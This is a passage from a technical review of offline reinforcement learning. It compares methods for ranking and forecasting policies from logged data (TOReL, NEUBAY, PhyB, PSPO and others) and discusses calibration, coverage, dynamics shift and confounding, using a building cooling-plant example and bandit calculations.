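A Half-Cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 16,000 samples are 16 episodes, or two for each of the eight policies the tuner compares at a time by default. That is very little in a simulator, but in the cooling plant it would mean 16 days of trials, some with poor policies. The 2025 version reported larger savings on D4RL, between 20,000 and more than 200,000 samples.

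Online tuning is harder with more candidates. Jackson and colleagues found that policies with occasional excellent episodes cause a temporary loss, which grows with the number of candidates.

### What a high correlation can hide

The correlation does not show how good the chosen setting is. The 2025 version gives the regrets needed to check this:

| Algorithm and dataset | Correlation | Average regret of all settings | Lowest regret | Regret of TOReL's choice |
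|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC, hopper-medium | 0.98 | 0.467 | 0.053 | 0.083 |
| MOReL, Brax walker | 0.99 | 0.625 | 0.415 | 0.554 |
| IQL, Brax half-cheetah | 0.29 | 0.203 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| MOPO, D4RL half-cheetah | 0.02 | 0.331 | 0.116 | 0.339 |
| MOReL, walker2d-medium-replay | −0.53 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For MOReL on the Brax walker, TOReL's score correlated almost perfectly with real returns, but its choice closed only a third of the gap between the average setting and the best one. A score can correlate strongly with real returns by separating hopeless settings from usable ones, yet still rank the usable ones badly. With IQL on the Brax half-cheetah, the settings performed similarly, and TOReL found the best one despite a weak correlation. Across all 24 combinations in the 2025 version, TOReL's choice was better than the average setting in 19, equal in one and slightly worse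 in four.

The −0.53 made no difference to the outcome, since every MOReL setting on that dataset had a regret of 1.000. Jackson and colleagues' own MOReL runs there scored −0.2, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Selection cannot help when every candidate is bad, and a ranking alone does not show whether they all are.

The list of candidate settings also relies on earlier online trials. Fellows and colleagues used the settings suggested by Jackson and colleagues, who had drawn on the ranges in the original papers. Earlier researchers had developed many of those ranges by testing on the same benchmarks. A developer with a new cooling plant has no such list. In the 2025 version, Fellows and colleagues used real returns to identify ReBRAC as the best of the four algorithms, and TOReL selected only its settings. The simulated runs also used hard-coded rules for when an episode ends.

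Fellows and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, because the comparison already took about 2,000 experiments. In Jackson and colleagues' tests, five MOPO runs on hopper-medium had an average score of 46.6 with a standard deviation of 51.1, so the same settings can succeed in one run and fail in another. A developer can avoid this problem by deploying the exact policy that TOReL scored instead of retraining with the chosen settings.

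### Other selection methods in 2026

Some researchers still use the training critic to rank policies. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applies Paine and colleagues' workflow to bus holding, in which a controller delays buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. The paper ranks policies by the critic's average value in the last round of training. This method needs no extra model, but it relies on critics trained with different settings having comparable scales.

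*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) deals with agents that will keep learning after deployment. Its model predicts the outcome of an action from the most similar transitions in the log. For each setting, the agent learns from scratch inside this model, and the setting's score is the return the agent collects while learning. A setting that eventually produces an excellent policy can therefore score badly if the agent makes serious mistakes along the way.

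Two other papers allow a limited number of online trials. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with policies trained offline under different settings and looks for the best combination of starting policy and amount of fine-tuning. The policy that is best at deployment may not be the one that improves most. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* studies how to divide the trials between testing policies and improving them. It forecasts each policy's progress by fitting a straight line to its recent performance, and reports better results than fine-tuning a single policy or splitting the trials equally. An offline ranking such as TOReL's could shorten the list of policies before these trials begin.

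## NEUBAY and other Bayesian methods on data with gaps

If an action never appears in the log, analyzing the log cannot show what reward that action would have produced. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem to a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, called arms, and each choice gives a reward of 0 or 1. The log holds 1,000 rewards, all from arm 0, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. After deployment, the agent has 100 pulls.

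Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble of small reward networks on this log. The networks all predicted a reward of about 0.5 for arm 0, but their predictions for arm 1 had about ten times the spread. A pessimistic agent is trained with a multiple of this spread subtracted from each reward, and it always chooses arm 0 if the multiple is large enough. The Bayesian agent, which has no such penalty, tries arm 1 for a while and then keeps whichever arm seems better. In tests where arm 1's chance of giving a reward ranged from 1% to 99%, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the pessimistic one when arm 1 was the worse arm, and much better when it was the better one.

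A simple rule gives a rough idea of how much reward the agent could gain or lose. The agent pulls arm 1 ten times, keeps pulling it if it gives a reward at least six times, and otherwise returns to arm 0 permanently. The table shows the calculated average reward per pull for the same five values of arm 1 as in the tests.

| True mean of arm 1 | Always arm 0 | Ten trial pulls | Better arm from the start |
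|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

We can estimate the return of "always arm 0" almost exactly from the log, but that policy's regret could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 per pull. With ten trial pulls of arm 1, the regret is at most 0.05 per pull whatever that arm's reward, but the return could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

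### The prior sets the estimate

With a uniform prior on the mean of arm 1, the posterior given the log is also uniform, and the predicted return of the trial rule is 0.60 per pull. With a Beta(1, 4) prior, which puts arm 1's expected chance of a reward at 20%, the predicted return of the same rule is 0.47, so staying with arm 0 looks better. Both priors fit the log equally well, and another million rewards from arm 0 would not change that.

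A neural ensemble has no explicit prior for arm 1, but its starting weights have a similar effect. Each network receives the chosen arm as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for arm 0 and (0, 1) for arm 1. The second number is zero throughout the log, so the data provides no signal for adjusting the weights attached to it, which stay close to their random initial values. The predictions for arm 1 depend on the range of those values, the network's design and whatever the later layers learned from arm 0. Changing the initial range may therefore change the predicted return without any new data about arm 1.

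Choi, Zhao and colleagues, in *Diversification of Adaptive Policy for Effective Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shape this spread deliberately. Their method, MoDAP, keeps training the dynamics models while the policy learns. It trains each model to fit the log but also rewards models whose simulated runs are easy to tell apart, so a small ensemble gives the policy more variety to adapt to. However, the spread of returns in a gap then depends on how strongly the developer rewards variety, so it cannot be read as a probability distribution over real outcomes.

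### The environment as a hidden variable

Ghosh and colleagues express the search for an adaptive policy as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. In their "epistemic POMDP", the hidden part is the identity of the environment, which is drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary state and has to infer which environment it is in from what happens. The draws represent the developer's uncertainty about the real building, whose coils do not change between episodes.

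Ghosh and colleagues prove that a Bayes-optimal policy needs only the current state and the relative belief, which compares each environment's probability now with its probability at deployment:

$$b(h)(\mathcal{M})=\frac{P(\mathcal{M}\mid h,\mathcal{D})}{P(\mathcal{M}\mid\mathcal{D})}.$$

Here $h$ is the history since deployment. In the cooling plant, strong coils had a posterior probability of 90%. If the rooms overheat on the first afternoon with water at 12 °C, that probability drops to 56%, because overheating happens on 10% of such afternoons with strong coils and 70% with weak ones. The relative belief is then 0.63 for strong coils and 4.4 for weak ones, and the policy can respond by returning to colder water.

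In the bandit, the ordinary state never changes, so a policy without memory can only choose a fixed mix of the two arms. Under the uniform prior, every such mix has an expected reward of 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the trial rule.

The estimate also depends on keeping the environment fixed within an episode. For the machine with an unknown survival rate, the posterior mean value was 3.45. Redrawing the rate at every step would give 3.08, the value of a machine with the average survival rate, and the agent could learn nothing useful from earlier steps.

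### How NEUBAY uses long simulated runs

NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' algorithm, approximates the epistemic POMDP with 100 equally weighted dynamics networks. Each simulated run starts from a random point in the log, with the real history up to that point, and uses a single network throughout. The policy is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from step to step, here for up to 1,000 steps.

Without a penalty, the main danger is overestimation by the critic, the learned value function. A simulated run of $H$ steps gives the critic the training target

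$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}).$$

The rewards in the sum come from the model. The last term is the critic's estimate of the return after the run, which tends to be too high because the policy favors actions that the critic overrates. A longer run discounts this term more heavily but lets more model error accumulate. The next table assumes that the critic's estimate is 50 too high at the end of the run, $\gamma=0.99$, and rewards are between 0 and 1. Its last two columns apply the simulation argument to one-step model errors $\alpha$ of 0.001 and 0.01.

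| Steps | Error from the critic | Largest error in simulated rewards, $\alpha=0.001$ | Largest error in simulated rewards, $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.5 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 45.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 26.3 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| 256 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 42.4 |
| 512 | 0.3 | 8.7 | 49.2 |

With the more accurate model, 512 steps give the smallest total. With the less accurate one, 512 steps are no better than three, and around 64 steps is preferable. Long runs therefore help only while the model remains accurate, which is consistent with the usual warning about compounding errors. Ni and colleagues also derive a bound on the critic's error relative to the policy's value in the learned model. Even if that error were zero, the policy's value in the model could still differ from its value in the real environment.

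NEUBAY therefore ends a run when the networks disagree more than they do on any state and action in the log. In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of run length was between 64 and 512 steps. The networks also use layer normalisation, which rescales their internal features to a fixed length. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the distance travelled grows at most linearly with the number of steps, though the direction can still be wrong. In 18 tests of the dynamics models, prediction errors exploded in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it.

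The experiments support the argument about run length. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit on disagreement to its 90th percentile in the log, runs shrank to roughly 1–10 steps. The average score on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and scores were 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets in this comparison. In these failures, the critic's values far exceeded the policy's actual performance. Short runs also scored poorly when the run length was fixed. On a Hopper log with medium and expert data, the score was 115.8 with 256 steps, 3.2 with 10 and 1.7 with 3.

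The cut-off also limits what NEUBAY can learn about gaps in the data. In the bandit, where the networks disagree ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0, it would end every run at the first pull of arm 1. The critic's estimate of the value of exploring would then be a guess. Ni and colleagues avoided this by simulating all 100 pulls in the bandit, where errors can't build up because the state doesn't change. In the larger tasks, NEUBAY learns to adapt mainly to differences between networks that are no larger than their differences on the logged data.

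This may be why memory mattered less than the theory suggests. Removing memory lowered the average score only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, a similar benchmark with narrower logs. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. Without memory, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 on the four datasets where NEUBAY had any success.

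### Results by data quality

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on 33 datasets. NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven, and its lead was statistically significant on three of those. The table gives the number of datasets where its score was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

| Type of log | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
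| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

A low-quality log comes from a random or poor policy, so a new policy loses little by acting differently. Pessimistic methods usually did better on narrow logs, which come from a competent policy that rarely varies its actions. On the medium-quality Hopper log, NEUBAY scored 54, while the best pessimistic method scored 111. Adding a moderate penalty to NEUBAY raised its Hopper score to 106 but lowered its scores on other datasets, including from 106 to 78 on the medium-quality Walker log.

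Pessimistic methods still had higher average scores than NEUBAY on each benchmark: 83.6 to 80.1 on D4RL locomotion, 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL and 64.9 to 28.8 on AntMaze. NEUBAY's results also varied between training runs. Its record score of 106 on the Walker log had a standard deviation of 23 over six runs, so a developer who trains one policy could get a much lower score.

These scores depend on online tuning. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the learning rate of the memory and the share of real data in training based on the final policy's return in the true environment. On D4RL locomotion, they tried up to 15 combinations and reported the best. They acknowledge the online tuning and suggest selecting settings under the learned posterior instead, as TOReL does.

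Ni and colleagues also did not test predicted returns against real ones. They plot the critic's average value over logged states and actions next to the policy's score, which can reveal severe overestimation. But the critic's value is a discounted return from states throughout the log, while the score is a rescaled return for complete episodes, so the gap between them doesn't measure forecast error. A developer could run the finished policy in each of the 100 networks and examine the spread of returns, though the runs would have to continue past the cut-off to cover whole episodes. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that simulates whole episodes and can estimate a policy's return directly. It uses an uncertainty penalty when learning a policy.

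### What other methods call a posterior

Chen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, stay close to Bayes' rule. They start with equal weights on the networks in an ensemble. After each transition, they multiply each network's weight by the probability it gave to the observed reward and next state, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. A tree search then looks ahead through possible actions, outcomes and updated weights. Because of the rescaling, the best network gains weight even if all of them predict badly, so Chen and colleagues also subtract a penalty where the networks' value predictions disagree.

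They prove that after $E$ simulations, the search's estimate $\hat V$ satisfies

$$\left|\hat V-V_p^*\right|\le C_0E^{-\gamma_0}+\gamma^{d_{\max}}\epsilon_V,$$

where $C_0$ and $\gamma_0$ are positive constants, $d_{\max}$ is the search depth and $\epsilon_V$ limits the critic's error at the end of the search. More computation brings the estimate closer to $V_p^*$, but this is the best value in the penalised model. The amount of logged data does not appear in the formula. The search does produce a number before deployment, but it is a lower bound on the real return only if the penalty is large enough to cover the model's error, the same condition as for MOPO.

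*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces PhyB, which gives more weight to models that predict worse futures. For each state and action, it keeps the $k$ models with the lowest predicted next value $q_i$ and weights them in proportion to $\exp(-q_i/\lambda)$. If three models predict 40, 50 and 60, with $k=2$ and $\lambda=10$, the first gets 73% of the weight and the second 27%. The weighted average is 42.7, compared with a plain average of 50 over all three. The log influences the weights through the trained models and the critic, but a model gains no weight for predicting the log well. PhyB's "posterior" is therefore closer to adjustable pessimism than to the result of Bayes' rule.

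PhyB's theorem does concern the real return. If the ensemble contains the true dynamics with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected overestimate is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\,\delta\Delta+\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}\log k,$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the true dynamics can be, in total variation, from the closest available model. Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's value as a strict lower bound when the ensemble is certain to contain the true dynamics. However, the second term remains in that case unless $k=1$. With $k=2$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it allows an overestimate of 6.9 on a scale from −100 to 100. The first term is far more sensitive. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.1$, it is nearly 2,000. Lin and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet with good coverage and many models, but a finite set of neural networks will almost never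 contain the exact dynamics of a continuous environment, least of all in a gap.

PSPO (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*) limits how far the policy moves from a reference policy instead of penalizing uncertainty. It weights each model $T$ by how well it agrees with the current critic. Starting from equal weights, PSPO makes the weight of $T$ proportional to $\exp(-\beta F(T))$, where $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the critic's values and the values obtained by looking one step ahead in $T$.

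Suppose a model with strong coils implies a value of 60 for warm water, and a model with weak coils implies 50. With $\beta=0.05$ and the same log, the strong-coil model receives 95% of the weight if the critic's value is 58, but 5% if it is 52. Lin and colleagues prove that a small enough policy update improves the return for fixed weights, and give conditions under which the weights, critic and policy converge to one mutually consistent solution. That solution can still be wrong about the coils. Their proofs concern returns in the weighted ensemble, so they do not show that PSPO's value is a good estimate of the real return.

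PhyB and PSPO also differ from the epistemic POMDP because their main objectives redraw the model at every step. Their policies depend only on the current state, so they cannot identify which environment they are in.

### Exploring after deployment

A Bayes-optimal policy may spend its first days in a real building learning what the logged data left uncertain. In the cooling example, the adaptive policy, which tries warm water first, has the best average return. Its return is 118 with strong coils but only 90 with weak ones, compared with 100 for cold water alone. Cold water therefore has the better worst case and, because the chance of weak coils is 10%, the better 5th percentile. If that chance were 4%, the adaptive policy would have the better 5th percentile.

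The bandit gives a good argument for the average-case objective. Since arm 1 might give no reward, a worst-case agent never tries it, however many pulls remain, and may lose almost half a point on every pull. The ten trial pulls lose at most five points in total, which matters less over a longer deployment. An owner with many buildings can also accept losses in some for larger gains in others. But this works only if the buildings differ. If they all have the same model of coil, one wrong assumption will cause a loss in all of them at once.

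Ni and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They define a coverage coefficient that averages over models in the posterior, whereas the theory of pessimism uses the worst model. The average can be finite even when the worst case is infinite. They also construct a bandit in which the Bayesian policy beats the pessimistic one by a provable margin. Their lower bound on the pessimistic policy's loss holds for any fixed mix of arms chosen from the log, so the Bayesian policy's advantage in this example comes from adapting after deployment. They argue that their own bound needs only partial coverage, while SOReL's needs full coverage because it takes the worst case over all policies.

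A finite coefficient can still be very large. If the real coils are strong, but the posterior gives weak coils a 10% probability and the strong-coil model has a squared error of 0.0001, a warm-water policy has a coefficient of about 400. More data at 6–9 °C would reduce the squared error, but halving that error would double the coefficient. The regret bound depends on the coefficient divided by the amount of data, so it may not shrink as the log grows.

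Worst-case and percentile objectives make more sense when a loss is irreversible or falls on someone who did not agree to the experiment, such as a patient. They also suit an owner with a single plant, who cannot offset a loss there with gains elsewhere. But a percentile still depends on the assumptions in the prior wherever data is missing, and a worst case depends on which environments the developer assumes are possible. If warm water could destroy a compressor but no network in the ensemble predicts this, neither objective will reflect this risk.

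In the cooling plant, the adaptive policy has the better average if the probability of strong coils is above 36%. Without the two accidental afternoons at 12 °C, that probability would be 50% and the adaptive policy would still have the better average, 104 to 100, but only because of the prior. The developer could tell the owner more by reporting that the adaptive policy returns 118 if the coils are strong and 90 if they are not. The owner could then set a minimum acceptable return and choose the policy with the best average among those that meet it.

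A fallback policy can limit the harm done by exploring. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents an algorithm that sets a limit on some harm, such as hours in overheated rooms. Before each new action, the algorithm adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following a cautious policy. If the total would reach the limit, it switches to the cautious policy immediately. With a limit of 10 hours and 4 already used, it would allow an action with a pessimistic estimate of 5 more hours but not one with 7, ignoring discounting. The total stays within the limit with high probability in every episode if the cautious policy is safe and the model's error bars contain the true dynamics everywhere. Where the log has a gap, the developer cannot confirm the condition on the error bars from the data, and has to justify it with knowledge of the equipment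 or a small supervised trial.

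## What the cases share and when their estimates can be trusted

Most of the methods described so far build a set of plausible environments from the log and run a policy in them. The table compares these methods and importance sampling, which needs no model of the environment.

| Method | Posterior or substitute | What it estimates | Guarantee | Main assumption | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
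| Exact posterior | Dirichlet, from transition counts | Distribution of any policy's return | Unbiased on average over the prior, even after selection | The prior is right and the state is complete | Mail-order data, using similar classical formulas: one-standard-deviation error bars held the true value in 68.8% of subsamples |
| Bootstrapped models | Models fitted to resampled logs | Lower bound for a fixed policy | Approximate, for large logs | The model class fits, and the log contains the failures that matter | Mountain Car: well under 5% of bounds too high, given more than two trajectories |
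| Capped importance sampling | None | Lower bound for a fixed policy | Valid for a log of any size | Known behaviour probabilities, independent trajectories | Advertising simulator: bound of 0.077 for a policy worth 0.086 |
| MOReL and MOPO | Ensemble with pessimistic rewards | Lower bound on return | Valid if the error estimate is | The estimate covers the real error everywhere | MOReL on Hopper: a true lower bound at four of six settings |
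| SOReL | Ensemble | Median return and its range | Limit on regret, none for the median | The ensemble resembles the posterior, and coverage is broad | Simulated tasks: average error less than a quarter of FQE's |
| TOReL | Ensemble | Ranking of policies | None | Errors are similar for all candidates | Strong correlation with real returns in 18 of 28 tests |
| NEUBAY | 100 equally weighted networks | A policy, with no forecast of its return | Limit on regret | Good coverage on average over the posterior | Best average score on 7 of 33 datasets |

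The theorems for neural ensembles rely on quantities that nobody can compute from a log, while the best results come from simulators. Fellows and colleagues, for example, tested SOReL in simulated environments, with broad data that they collected specifically for it. Whether such a result holds for a new log depends on the conditions below.

### Models and priors that allow for the truth

In CliffWorld, the models that could not represent linear dynamics settled on a wrong bound, however long the log became. A good score on held-out data does not rule this out. The usual score is the log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each outcome. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* that the posterior information loss (PIL) on logged states and actions equals the log-loss minus the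 entropy of the real environment, which is the loss that even the true model would have. This entropy is unknown, so held-out data can show which of two models is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is.

Suppose a model gives every afternoon a 70% chance of cool rooms, and the rooms are cool on 70% of held-out afternoons, so its log-loss is 0.61. If the outcomes are random given everything in the log, the model's PIL is zero. If the recorded humidity determines every outcome but the model ignores it, the PIL is 0.61.

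A posterior predictive check can find the second problem. The developer draws environments from the posterior, simulates a new log in each, and compares features of the simulated logs with the real one. Here, comparing humid afternoons with dry ones would expose the error. The check can also compare the order of events. Suppose 10 of 100 afternoons were too hot and five of those came in a row. A model that treats afternoons as independent would produce such a run in fewer than one in 3,000 simulated logs with ten hot afternoons, so the plant probably has faults that last for days and that the model leaves out.

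These checks depend on someone thinking of the right feature, and they can't test the forecast where the log has no data. There the forecast comes from the prior, as with the unseen arm of the bandit. A developer can repeat the forecast under every prior that the owner finds reasonable, and if the decision changes between priors, the logged data aren't enough to decide.

### Coverage of the states the policy reaches

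Developers often hope that a model will generalise from the logged states to the missing ones. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this can fail even under generous assumptions. A problem lasts $H$ steps, and each state and action has $d$ known features, which form a vector of length at most 1. They assume that:

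- for every policy, the expected future return at each step is exactly a weighted sum of the features;
- the data at each step cover all directions among the features as evenly as possible, so that the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is $1/d$, the largest value it can have.

In ordinary regression, these two assumptions would be enough for accurate predictions everywhere. Over $H$ steps, however, any algorithm needs on the order of

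$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

samples in the worst case to estimate a policy's return to within a constant error with 90% probability.

The proof uses a problem where each step has $d/2$ ordinary states, which the log covers evenly, and one special state that never appears in the log. The special state's features are the sum of $d/2$ ordinary feature vectors, divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times the value of taking the first of the two actions in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the value grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d/2}$ with each step back from the end.

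For $d=20$ and $H=10$, the factor over the whole run is 100,000. The only informative data are final rewards of 1 or −1. The policy's return is 1 if these rewards average 0.00001 and zero if they average zero. Telling these cases apart takes about 10 billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

An exact posterior would be correct here, but it would not help an owner who has to decide. Starting from even odds, it would typically still be within one percentage point of 50% after a million final rewards, so it would give the return as either 0 or 1, with almost equal probability. An ensemble whose networks all extrapolate in the same way could instead give a single confident figure.

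Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. The policy's states can be close enough to the logged ones that the error grows little at each step, or the model can satisfy a stronger condition called policy completeness. Policy completeness requires that whenever the values at the next step are a weighted sum of the features, the reward plus the expected next value is one too. Assuming only that values are linear in the features therefore does not reduce the coverage a log needs.

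A developer can check coverage by simulating the policy and seeing how often it leaves the logged conditions, but the simulation may be wrong about where the policy goes. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress camera images into a learned internal state and predict from that state. Some simulated runs that began in unfamiliar conditions drifted back to familiar ones, so the ensemble's disagreement fell while the real error stayed high. If the familiar region had high rewards, the model also overestimated returns. An ensemble that worked directly with joint positions and speeds became unstable instead, and its disagreement rose. Berger and colleagues call the evidence for this drift qualitative, but the drift means that a simulated run staying near the log does not prove coverage.

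The PIL has a related difficulty. The limit on regret that Fellows and colleagues derive from it uses its average over the states the policy visits, so an estimate from logged states has to be reweighted by how often the policy would reach each one. Where coverage is poor, the developer can restrict the policy to better-covered actions or collect a small amount of data where it matters, such as the two afternoons at 12 °C in the cooling plant.

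### Calibration of the ensemble

Disagreement within an ensemble can track where errors are large and still be a very poor estimate of their size. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, used ten 20-second recordings to test the released model of *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which uses the disagreement among five predictors as a penalty when training a four-legged robot. Over 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of the errors were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normally distributed, the predicted standard deviation would have to be about 17 times as large to reach 68%.

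This is partly because the released code averages the five predictions after each step and gives every predictor this average as its next input, so their separate errors cannot build up. When Singh fed each predictor its own predictions instead, coverage rose to 33%. This is another reason to keep one environment fixed throughout a simulated run, as SOReL and NEUBAY do. The five predictors also share most of their network, so their predictions cannot differ over anything that the shared part leaves out.

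Singh then rescaled the spread separately for each run length, using nine recordings, and tested the result on the tenth. This restored the coverage of the one-standard-deviation interval but not of the two-standard-deviation interval. The correction failed in the tails, where an owner who cares about the 5th percentile needs it most. Singh tested only one robot with one gait and trained no policy. The original paper used the spread as a penalty, not as an interval, and a developer can offset a constant error in scale by adjusting the penalty's strength.

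*UNIQ* (2026) is more favourable to ensembles. It cites earlier work in which disagreement was low on familiar data and high on unfamiliar data, and calls ensembles well calibrated. But it also finds that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task, and adjusts it using errors on separate data, a method called conformal calibration. Both papers support using disagreement to compare states, but not treating its raw value as a probability.

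To check calibration, SOReL compares the model's squared error with the variance across the ensemble. With an exact posterior and a correct prior, the two are equal on average. When Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on Half-Cheetah logs of different sizes, the check flagged the small ones, where the forecasts were unreliable. But because the check averages over logged states, it can miss a variance that is too small in some states and too large in others.

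Simulation-based calibration tests whether the posterior is computed correctly. The developer draws an environment from the prior, simulates a log in it, computes the posterior and records the true value's rank among the posterior draws. If the computation is correct, every rank should be equally common over many repetitions. If an approximate posterior for the machine with 8 survivals in 10 trials had half the correct standard deviation, the true value would fall below the stated 5th percentile about 19% of the time, so the error would be easy to find.

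This test takes a lot of compute for neural networks because each repetition requires training a new ensemble. A version that takes less compute treats one trained network as the real environment and repeats the whole process, including the choice of policy, on logs simulated in it. If a 90% range has its stated coverage, the true value will fall outside it five or more times in 20 repetitions only about 4% of the time. Neither version tests the prior, since the true environments come from it.

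### Long runs and policy search

By the simulation argument, small one-step errors can grow with the square of the effective horizon, so the usual one-step test may favour the wrong model. Singh trained the robot model both on one-step predictions and on its own multi-step predictions, and held out each recording once. On short stretches, one-step training gave a slightly lower error for the next step. After 368 steps (about seven seconds), its error was 5.9 times that of multi-step training. On the two held-out recordings examined in more detail, the one-step model did worse than always predicting the average state.

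The log can reveal such failures if the test runs are long enough. The developer can start the model at the beginning of a held-out episode, feed in the logged actions and compare the predicted total reward with the real total. The developer can also simulate the behaviour policy and compare its predicted return with the logged return. If the operators earned 100 and the model predicts 92 for them, there is little reason to trust its forecasts for other policies. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because it only shows that the model works for the states and actions the operators' behaviour covered.

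Policy search can exploit model errors that none of these tests detect. SOReL is exposed to the optimizer's curse because it trains and scores its policy in the same ensemble. If the log were split, as Mannor and colleagues proposed for the mail-order data, a second ensemble fitted to the held-out part could score the policy. A much lower second score would be a warning sign, but a small drop would not rule out an error that both ensembles share.

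### Dynamics that change after the log ends

For problems with a single decision, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) separates changes in how often each situation occurs from changes in what an action does. The first kind is easier to handle. Suppose a cooling policy returns 120 on mild days and 80 on hot ones. If 20% of logged days were hot, its average return is 112. If the share of hot days rises to half, the average falls to 100. The best action for each kind of day stays the same, and the developer can recalculate the average return if the log has enough hot days.

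If the operators replace the coils, even the best action may change. Data from elsewhere can sometimes help. Liao and colleagues show how to combine data from one source that responds to actions as the new environment does with data from another that has the same conditions. For example, operators could estimate how costs depend on humidity from an identical plant's records in another city, and how often each level of humidity occurs from local weather records. This requires knowing which parts are the same in both places, usually from engineering knowledge.

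Another approach is to train a policy that tolerates a range of dynamics. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) builds this range from an ensemble of dynamics models fitted to a small amount of data from the new environment. One of its theoretical results assumes that the ensemble's prediction error is small, and the paper acknowledges that this is difficult to achieve with so little data.

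A developer can look for past changes in the dynamics by fitting a model to the earlier part of the log and testing it on the later part. Future changes appear only after deployment, and ensemble disagreement may not reveal them. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors to model a simulated robot pushing a block, then changed the physics during a run. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but the predictors' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs, below its normal 5% false-alarm rate.

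Khan and Šiljak found that the predictors did not use the block's responses to earlier pushes, so a change in friction would not make their predictions disagree, and adding more predictors would not have helped. However, the gap between each prediction and the next real observation rose to 2.08 times its normal level when friction changed. Monitoring prediction errors after deployment is therefore a better safeguard against changed dynamics than monitoring disagreement, although it works only once the change has begun to have an effect.

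### Hidden reasons for the logged actions

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the logged actions and their outcomes. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from sepsis treatment. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay antibiotics and make the patient's condition worse, so the records may exaggerate the harm done by the delay.

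Confounding can make a return estimate wrong even when held-out prediction is excellent. In another invented example, a tenant of the office building runs laboratory ovens on half of afternoons. The operators hear about this by telephone, but it is not in the log. They use warm water on 90% of afternoons without the ovens and 10% with them. Warm water keeps the rooms cool on 95% of afternoons without the ovens and 45% with them. Warm water returns 120 if the rooms stay cool and 20 otherwise, while cold water always returns 100.

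| Warm-water afternoons | Share with ovens on | Rooms stay cool | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 10% | 90% | 110 |
| After deployment, always using warm water | 50% | 70% | 90 |

With $u$ for the state of the ovens, the log gives the first of these probabilities, but the owner needs the second:

$$P(\text{cool}\mid\text{warm})=\sum_u P(\text{cool}\mid\text{warm},u)\,P(u\mid\text{warm})=0.9(0.95)+0.1(0.45)=0.90,$$

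$$P(\text{cool}\mid do(\text{warm}))=\sum_u P(\text{cool}\mid\text{warm},u)\,P(u)=0.5(0.95)+0.5(0.45)=0.70.$$

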